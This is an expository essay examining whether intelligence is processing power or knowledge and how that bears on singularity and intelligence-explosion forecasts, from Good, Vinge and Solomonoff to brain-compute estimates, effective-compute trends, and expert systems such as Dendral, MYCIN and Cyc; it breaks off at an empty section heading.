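# Intelligence as processing power and knowledge, and the theories behind singularity forecasts

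## The claim, its origins and the terms needed

A technological singularity is a hypothetical stage in history at which machine intelligence rises so fast, and so far past the human level, that earlier ways of predicting the future stop working. Mathematicians and computer scientists first discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, science-fiction writers made it popular, and researchers at large AI companies now write about it at length. Forecasts differ in their dates and mechanisms, but nearly all treat intelligence as a quantity that machines could increase by improving machines. How fast intelligence could grow depends on what it consists of.

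### Good's argument

Most of these forecasts go back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

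This argument depends heavily on the word "better". Good supposed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the money. An earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, presents the same idea as a series of steps. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby costs many times as much, and matching the baby Newton costs a small percentage more. Good places the lizard, the baby and Newton on a single scale, and assumes that more money moves a machine up it, but never says what the scale measures.

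An ultraintelligent machine can be defined without an account of intelligence, since one can recognise such a machine by comparing its performance with people's. But a forecaster needs that account to predict an intelligence explosion, because the prediction depends on knowing that whatever made the first machine good at design can keep increasing with the resources available to the machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that the argument presupposes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, and he assumes both for simplicity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) objects that without an account of intelligence, nobody can say what a society of ultraintelligent beings would look like, or even who would notice the explosion.

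### Computing and knowing

The simplest account of intelligence is that a system does well because it computes a lot, knows a lot, or both. Processing power (or compute) is the number of elementary operations a system can perform per second, or in total on a task. Knowledge is the information about the world or a task that a system already holds, whether as stored facts, learned parameters, or assumptions its designers built in.

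Chess shows the difference between processing power and knowledge, because a program can win by examining millions of positions or by looking up a stored reply. Good called beating a grandmaster with a stored opening trap a "hollow victory", and proposed shuffling the back-row pieces before each game. His version allows 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, so memorised openings lose their value while the general principles of play still hold. If a program kept winning after the shuffle, its success would depend more on calculation, though perhaps not entirely, since general principles are also knowledge.

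Good gave figures for both processing power and knowledge. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons and expected electronic components to run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, though he thought a machine would probably need very many of them working in parallel. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which machines of the 1960s could already store. The hard part was retrieving the right statement at the right moment. Retrieval takes computation, so the two parts are harder to separate in a working system than in theory. Evidently Good did not think his ladder measured storage. His 1962 essay describes a fallback scenario in which machines have an immense memory but never get beyond a little intelligence. These machines would still transform research and translate languages, but most of their writing and music would seem uninspired.

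### Operations, bits and programs

An elementary operation is a step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A processor that performs a billion operations per second completes about 86 trillion in a day, which a processor performing 10<sup>15</sup> per second would complete in under a tenth of a second. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At the lower estimate, a person doing one sum per second would need about 32 million years to perform as many operations as the brain does in one second.

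The unit of information is the bit, the amount one learns from the result of a fair coin flip. More generally, learning that something with probability *p* is true yields −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, a measure Good also used. Learning which of eight equally likely doors hides a prize yields three bits, and being told something one was already certain of yields none.

Theorists use an idealised computer to define how much information an object contains in itself, apart from anyone's expectations. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. For example, a machine might replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with 0, moving right after each replacement, and stop at a blank. Given 0110, it leaves 1001. A *universal* Turing machine has a table that lets it read any other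 machine's table from the tape and carry out its steps, so with the right program it can do the work of any Turing machine. An ordinary computer would be universal in this sense if its memory had no limit. All universal machines can compute the same things, and a faster processor only produces the answer sooner.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program amounting to "write 0 a million times" produces it, and the number one million fits into 20 bits. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string. Switching to another universal machine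 changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, which is a problem for theories of intelligence built on it, including Hutter's theory of an ideal agent called AIXI.

The binary digits of π fall between these two cases. They look like coin flips, yet a short program can generate a million of them. The program takes time to compute the digits, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only its length. A system that needs the digits can store all million bits, or store the short program and spend the operations to run it. Knowledge and processing power can therefore often substitute for each other.

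However, Kolmogorov complexity does not measure useful knowledge. The record of coin flips has nearly the highest complexity a string of its length can have, but it does not help predict the next flip. Conversely, Hutter notes that a library of all possible books has no information content, because a trivial rule generates them all.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. For example, 2<sup>*t*</sup> doubles whenever *t* rises by one. It becomes very large but has a finite value at every date. A current example is effective compute, which is processing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for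 better algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity. The simplest case is *x* = 1/(1−*t*), whose rate of change is *x*<sup>2</sup>, whereas the rate of change of 2<sup>*t*</sup> is about 0.69 times its current size. Each doubling of 1/(1−*t*) takes half the time left before *t* = 1. Starting from *t* = 0, the first takes a half, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings occur before *t* = 1.

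| *t* | 2<sup>*t*</sup> | 1/(1−*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | infinite |

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was of world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the curve implied doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each is roughly half the time then remaining. Actual population followed the curve until the 1990s and then fell below it.

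The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. He also did not expect the crush, according to Rocha (2026) in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, because he thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold population in check.

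Still, the episode ought to worry anyone who extrapolates a curve of this kind, because the curve fit the data well for two millennia without any sign of where it would break. Forecasters of machine intelligence have even less evidence, since Genewein and colleagues find no historical precedent for AI systems improving AI to which one could fit a model. They expect friction in any finite system to bend a hyperbolic curve into an S-shape well before the point where it becomes infinite, but nobody knows where the bend would come. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a similar warning about his own equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), writing that infinities in science usually mark the place where the equations stop being valid.

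### From Good to Google DeepMind

The word "singularity" is older than Good's argument. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Good supplied a mechanism, and Solomonoff put it into equations in which artificial researchers shorten the time that computing costs take to halve. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word to the mechanism. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point past which existing models of the world fail, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished a human-level mind that merely runs fast from one that is better in some deeper way, which he admitted was hard to describe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in *The Singularity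 Is Near* (2005). Chalmers then recast Good's reasoning as numbered premises that philosophers could challenge one at a time, and Hutter's paper followed as a supplement to his. Hutter and Shane Legg, who had together devised a mathematical measure of intelligence, also co-wrote the Google DeepMind report of June 2026. In it, Genewein and colleagues use that measure to give their idea of superintelligence some formal grounding, and they treat explosive growth as a possibility that cannot be ruled out.

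### Speed, intelligence and infinity

The word "singularity" has acquired several meanings. Chalmers lists a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences; a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity; and a moderate sense, which he prefers, in which Good's mechanism operates whether or not anything becomes infinite.

Hutter defines the terms more exactly. A *speed explosion* is a rapid increase in computational resources, which lets minds run faster. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. A *singularity* is an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. If machines went from human level to vastly above it in a year and then stopped improving, that would be an intelligence explosion without a singularity. Hutter thinks a singularity in this strict sense is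 probably physically impossible, so the practical dispute is about explosions.

A speed explosion can occur without any increase in intelligence. If the owners of a computer-simulated society ran the whole simulation a thousand times faster, including both the inhabitants and their surroundings, a year of its history would pass in under nine hours. The inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see the real world, which would seem to have slowed down. They would make exactly the same decisions as they would have at the original speed, so they would be no more intelligent.

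If the owners speed up only one inhabitant, the case is less clear. That inhabitant has more time to think between events and should decide better if its way of thinking makes use of the extra time. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw. Chalmers holds that in principle a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. But Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with improving algorithms.

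### What a forecast must answer

Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion must first say what they are measuring. Processing speed can be measured in operations per second, but "intelligence", as Good used the word, has no unit. The choice of scale can even produce an infinity. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score *t* rises steadily towards a perfect 1. If the same progress is reported as 1/(1−*t*), it goes to infinity, although the program plays no differently.

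The second question is what raises the quantity. Good's answer was money, but money buys processors, data and researchers' time, which have different prices and delays.

The third question is whether the quantity has a limit. In 1962, Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but he conceded in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an oversized company.

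The last question is whether each gain speeds up the next, because small differences in timing greatly change the result. Suppose a machine's first 10% improvement takes a year. If every further 10% also takes a year, growth is exponential. If each takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many improvements fit into ten years, and the formula has a singularity. If each takes a tenth longer than the one before, growth is linear, and after ten years the machine is twice as good as when it started.

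## Intelligence as processing power

Processing power is the easiest to count of the things money can buy for a machine, and forecasters have relied on it most. In the simplest version of the view that intelligence is processing power, a computer that performs as many operations per second as a human brain can be as intelligent as a human, and one that performs a thousand times as many can be far more intelligent. Vinge based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence largely on the trend in computer hardware.

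Some of the early evidence came from robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec listed what vision programs had achieved at each level of processing power. At one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), a program could follow a white line on a mottled background. At 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings. He concluded that AI tends to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had disagreed. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field was short of theoretical breakthroughs.

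### How much computing a brain does

Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10<sup>6</sup> × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

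The last step is the weak one because nobody knows whether the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little. His estimate had also risen from 10<sup>12</sup> in the 1970s to 10<sup>13</sup> in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons instead of comparing volumes.

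Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 signals per second, which comes to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> signals per second. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he used the round figure of 10<sup>16</sup>.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed these and many other estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. Besides counting signals and scaling up from a known part of the brain, he considered an upper limit from physics. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations per second. He found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup>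 is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

These estimates describe how much processing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the job without learning the smallest number that would. The estimates also assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

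### The forecasts and the machines of 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil turned estimates of the brain's processing power into dates by extrapolating the falling price of computing. Kurzweil's timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything* runs from cheap brain-level hardware in 2020 to a singularity in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2045 date seems to rest largely on the hardware trend and a guess about how much machine computation it takes to disrupt society.

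Carlsmith reports that a chip performing about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second cost about $10,000 in 2020, which can be compared with the earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s: 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Beaten tenfold by 2020 |
| Moravec, 1990s: 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000 by about 2030 | Ten times too expensive in 2020 |
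| Kurzweil: 10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 by about 2020 | A thousand times too expensive in 2020 |
| Kurzweil: computers simulate an entire human brain by 2025 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil: machines match human intelligence in range and subtlety by 2030 | Still open |

If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, a tenfold improvement takes about six years and a thousandfold improvement about 17. Moravec's $1,000 machine would then arrive around now, and Kurzweil's around 2037.

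Price aside, computers have long been fast enough to match most of these estimates. The fastest supercomputer in the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026) is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which performs about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. That is about 220 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain and 22,000 times Moravec's. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, LineShine could do thirty years of one brain's computing in about five days. So a lack of raw processing power cannot explain the remaining gap between machines and people, unless the brain needs far more operations than most of these estimates allow.

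The AI models of 2026 fit Kurzweil's forecast for 2030 better than one would expect from his hardware prices. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level. In one of their examples, AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Cheap personal machines mattered less than Moravec expected because most of the expense lies in training. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that takes about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But a company that trains one model can run many copies of it, which justifies spending much more. The evidence is therefore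 stronger for Moravec's claim that progress follows hardware than for the idea that brain-level hardware is sufficient. Supercomputers passed his 1980s estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> by 2004, and no human-level machine followed.

### The acceleration argument

If computers take over the research that makes computers faster, progress could feed on itself. Solomonoff put this idea into equations in 1985, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed it into a few lines in 1996, which Hutter quotes as a summary of the most compelling argument for a singularity. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI systems with human ability do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time. Two years after they reach the human level, their speed doubles, so they get through the next two years of thinking in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months,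 and so on. The total is finite:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After *n* doublings, speed is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times its starting value and 4/2<sup>*n*</sup> years remain. The speed at the end of each doubling is therefore 4/(4 − *t*). This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at *t* = 4.

Each line of this argument adds an assumption, the first being that the doubling can continue. Solomonoff pointed out that it had lasted only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and physical limits must end it at some point.

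Replacing "two years" with "two years of work" assumes that research causes the doubling and that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, speed would become infinite after eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much, speed would keep doubling every two years instead of at ever shorter intervals.

Chip designers have to wait for factories and test results, but counting their work in subjective years assumes that only thinking takes time. If a tenth of the original two years is waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten, each doubling takes at least about ten weeks, and growth settles into a very fast exponential without a singularity.

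Finally, the argument assumes that AI systems do all the research and that faster hardware speeds up their thinking proportionally. People who use computers as tools have not sped up nearly as much as their hardware. *Sustained Strong Recursion* imagines Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and doubts that their progress would drop to the 1998 rate. However, this is weak evidence about machines that do the thinking themselves, since a human engineer with a faster computer still thinks at the same speed.

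As soon as Yudkowsky posted a version of the argument to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why power should double every two subjective years. Yudkowsky later gave up the argument, which he says in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he used to make when he was seventeen. He no longer expects hardware trends to play much of a role, and thinks an AI would sooner improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers than wait for new chips. He is undecided about whether waiting for instruments would hold back researchers who thought faster. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be twice as frustrated about telescope time, but most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers limit the pace of work more than instruments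 do.

Solomonoff's own version is more gradual, because his artificial researchers cost money. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Then

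d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

In the first equation, the community grows with the computing power it buys. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community, and *A* = 0.173 means that it doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*. Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive spending. That takes about four and a half years if *R* = 1, eleven if *R* = 0.1 and 21 if *R* = 0.01, so with a hundredth of the budget it takes less than five times as long.

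Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and would cost a thousandth of that forty years later. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost 100 million dollars. If ten million dollars were spent each year from that point, the infinity would arrive around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, and expected a community perhaps a hundred times larger by then.

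### What a doubling buys

The argument so far is only about speed, and how much speed matters depends on what extra computation achieves. Chess provides the cleanest measurements. In its Elo rating system, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. A post by Princeton CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, plots the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Each doubling of computation therefore adds roughly the same number of points, which is called a logarithmic return.

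Whether that is bad news depends on how often computation doubles. Suppose each doubling adds 50 points. A gain of 1,000 points then takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the computation. That would take forty years if computation doubles every two years, or six years if it grows tenfold a year. On Yudkowsky's accelerating schedule, the twentieth doubling would finish about two minutes before the end of the fourth year.

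The Elo scale is also logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and each equal gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The same chess programs therefore improved exponentially when measured by odds.

A logarithmic return on the quality of each decision also does not determine how many decisions a machine can make. A mathematician who thinks twice as fast may prove twice as many theorems in a year without proving any that were previously out of reach. The acceleration argument requires only this increase in quantity, unless the next doubling depends on a discovery that only better researchers could make.

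Some programs do not benefit from extra computation. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-written knowledge and played no better on faster machines. Go programs began to benefit from faster hardware only after programmers adopted a new search method in the 2000s. Better programs can also reduce the hardware needed. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3, running on 2.8 billion operations per second, was far stronger than Kasparov. By Moravec's figure, Deep Blue had needed about a thousand times as many operations per second to narrowly beat him.

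### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute takes such improvements in software into account. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold each year, based on three trends. Hardware has improved 1.5-fold per year for six decades, and spending has grown 2.5-fold per year for one decade. Algorithms add a yearly factor of 3, which comes from studies of how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score, such as the image-recognition record of 2012.

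None of these factors is certain, and multiplying them compounds the errors. Genewein and colleagues call their total conservative and place it at the lower end of published estimates. They also cite newer work estimating that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, which would raise the total from 11-fold to 22.5-fold. Over ten years, 22.5-fold annual growth gives more than 3,000 times as much effective compute as tenfold annual growth. But if returns are logarithmic, the useful comparison is between 3.3 and 4.5 doublings a year, which is a much smaller difference.

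Spending will probably be the first factor to stop growing, since no company can multiply its budget by 2.5 every year for long. Even without that growth, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, which would double the work a fixed budget buys at least twice a year.

These figures count against the view that intelligence is simply processing power. Measured in doublings, faster hardware contributes only about a sixth of the growth and larger budgets more than a third. Better algorithms contribute nearly half, or more than half with the newer estimate, and they do not increase the number of operations a processor can perform per second.

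No one knows whether general ability increases with compute in the same way that chess skill does. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in capabilities as effective compute grows exponentially. They note that scores on many benchmarks have recently risen faster than linearly.

### Faster dogs and bigger brains

Vinge tested the idea of intelligence as speed by imagining a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. A dog's brain is smaller than a human's, but if it ran a thousand times faster, it would perform many more operations per second. If only operations per second mattered, the dog should then be more intelligent than a human. Hutter makes the same point about real animals when he says that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

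A defender of this view could reply that the dog has sufficient hardware but is running the wrong program. This is probably true, but it means that processing power only sets a limit on what a suitable program could do.

Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence by comparing cases in which an agent, its environment or both speed up. If both speed up equally, as with the simulated society on a faster computer, the agent's decisions don't change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to reason but gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information before each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter's example is an office worker who would get more done if slow colleagues answered faster. He expects both benefits to run out, because an agent can conclude only so much from limited evidence, and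 a limited mind can use only so much evidence.

He also asks about two programs that give exactly the same answers at different speeds. They would get the same mark on an exam without a time limit, but only the faster one might be usable for steering a car. Vinge thought it far-fetched but possible that hardware weaker than a brain could run a human-level mind slowly, and it seems odd to call such a mind stupid because it replies slowly. Genewein and colleagues treat speed as an addition to ability. By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and must also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

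The elephant is a problem for estimates based on brain size. An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has about three times as many neurons. By Moravec's conversion, matching it should take about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, three times the human figure. But nearly all of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer associated with reasoning and language, has only about a third as many neurons as ours. Counting only cortical neurons avoids this problem, but then the neurons' location and organisation matter as well as their number.

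### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than other animals. This distinction preserves what is right in the processing-power view, because more processing power can make a mind faster and allow more copies of it to run. The example of the sped-up dog shows only that more processing power does not automatically improve a mind's quality.

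How much a group gains from adding members depends on how well they can share their thoughts. In 1999 Kasparov played one game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from young chess stars. About 5,000 people took part in a typical vote. Yudkowsky judges that the team played far better than its strongest individual members, yet Kasparov won after four months. The comparison is not quite fair, since Kasparov was reading the team's discussions. But the players could exchange only words and suggested moves, whereas copies of an AI could exchange skills and memories directly. For this reason, Solomonoff expected that multiplying a large machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*.

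Bostrom argues that the three forms could eventually achieve the same things, because each could invent the technology to build the other two. Speed and numbers might therefore be enough to start an intelligence explosion, even if neither counts as greater intelligence. But the argument works only if the original minds are good enough to make the necessary discoveries, and a million fast dogs would not be. The amount of computing also doesn't explain why some human minds are so much better at discovery than others. Yudkowsky remarks that John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than anyone else's.

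## Intelligence as knowledge

If the amount of computing does not explain why some minds solve problems that others cannot, their knowledge might. By the 1980s many AI researchers believed this about machines, mostly because programs with a lot of expert knowledge were outperforming programs with clever general methods.

### The knowledge principle

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) defines intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution among what looks like an immense number of possibilities. According to its *knowledge principle*, a program performs a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about that task, including facts, methods and rules of thumb, and much less because of its general reasoning ability.

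Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with 64 atoms, Dendral started with 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how atoms bond cut these to 14.7 million, rules of thumb for one kind of measurement cut them to 1.28 million, and basic chemistry cut them to 1.07 million. Rules for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, then left only one. If all the structures were equally likely at the start, picking one takes about 25 bits of information, and the last step supplied 20 of them. Those 20 bits came partly from the new measurement, which Dendral could not have used without the rules.

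A computer with 43 million processors could have searched just as fast without the rules, but Lenat and Feigenbaum thought it was easier to ask a chemist for them. More generally, they preferred knowledge because the number of possibilities often grows exponentially with the size of a problem. Extra processors only divide the search time by a constant, while knowledge can slow the growth itself. But they thought a big enough increase in speed might be sufficient for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov ten years later.

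They expected returns on knowledge to rise and then fall. A program needs some minimum of knowledge before it can state the problem. After that, each new piece helps more than the last until the program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner, and from then on new pieces mostly cover rare cases. For many narrow tasks, 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence, and doubling that number brought the program most of the way to expertise. If this is right, a program can improve suddenly at a single task, but it should slow down as it approaches the best human experts.

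### MYCIN's blind test

Feigenbaum's colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. One of its rules, translated from code in *Details of the Consultation System*, applies when an unidentified organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. MYCIN then concludes, with a certainty of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN used a simple reasoning procedure, working backwards from possible conclusions through every relevant rule.

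In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN, a computer program, with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment the patients had received. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription, or that a program had written any.

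| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) |
| Best of five faculty specialists | 50 (62.5%) |
| Average of the five | 44.4 (55.5%) |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) |
| Resident | 36 (45%) |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings, which is too small a difference to mean much with ten cases. The study does show that a few hundred rules and a simple procedure could match specialists at choosing drugs for one disease. The student's result also supports the knowledge principle. MYCIN never chose drugs that would have left a treatable infection untreated. The student did so in three of the ten cases, despite having just spent six weeks in infectious diseases and being free to consult any textbook without a time limit.

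### What became of Cyc

Programs like MYCIN failed badly outside their speciality. Lenat and Feigenbaum joked that a skin-disease program might diagnose a rusty car with measles. They thought these programs needed common sense, meaning everything writers assume their readers already know. In 1984 Lenat started a project called Cyc to write it all down.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a person knows about a million things. One of the calculations behind this figure assumed that people form four new long-term memories an hour, or about 800,000 over the 200,000 hours between birth and adulthood. They expected that entering the million things into Cyc would take a decade, about 200 person-years of work and $50 million. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn by reading, and it would learn faster as its knowledge grew. After roughly another decade, it would reach human breadth and start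 doing its own research.

This forecast of accelerating machine intelligence does not depend on faster hardware. However, Lenat and Feigenbaum did not know whether discovery would speed up or slow down once the system passed the frontier of human knowledge and people could no longer teach it new facts.

The first stage went roughly to plan. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported about a million hand-written statements after a hundred person-years. But the system never began to learn on its own. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) put the total at tens of millions of statements and 2,000 person-years, ten times the forecast labour. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) put the cost at $200 million and called the project a failure. Cyc did find paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work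 with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies.

Cyc had trouble with reasoning as well as with the supply of facts. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had conjectured that existing methods of reasoning were good enough and only knowledge was missing. But Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out, and the team eventually switched it off. By 2023 Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. These could also count as knowledge, since the team often got the shortcuts by asking experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning. But if every useful procedure counts as knowledge, the knowledge principle is nearly impossible to refute.

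Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, have since acquired much of the knowledge Lenat wanted to put into Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues credit neural networks and databases of linked facts with much of the progress on Cyc's original uses, including translation and speech understanding. They still want a store of knowledge that people can inspect, because nobody can guarantee when a language model will use what it has learned.

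Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right that a machine needs an enormous amount of knowledge to handle ordinary language, but wrong that people would have to write the first million entries by hand. Their mistake fits what the AI researcher Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, which is that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge.

### Accumulated culture

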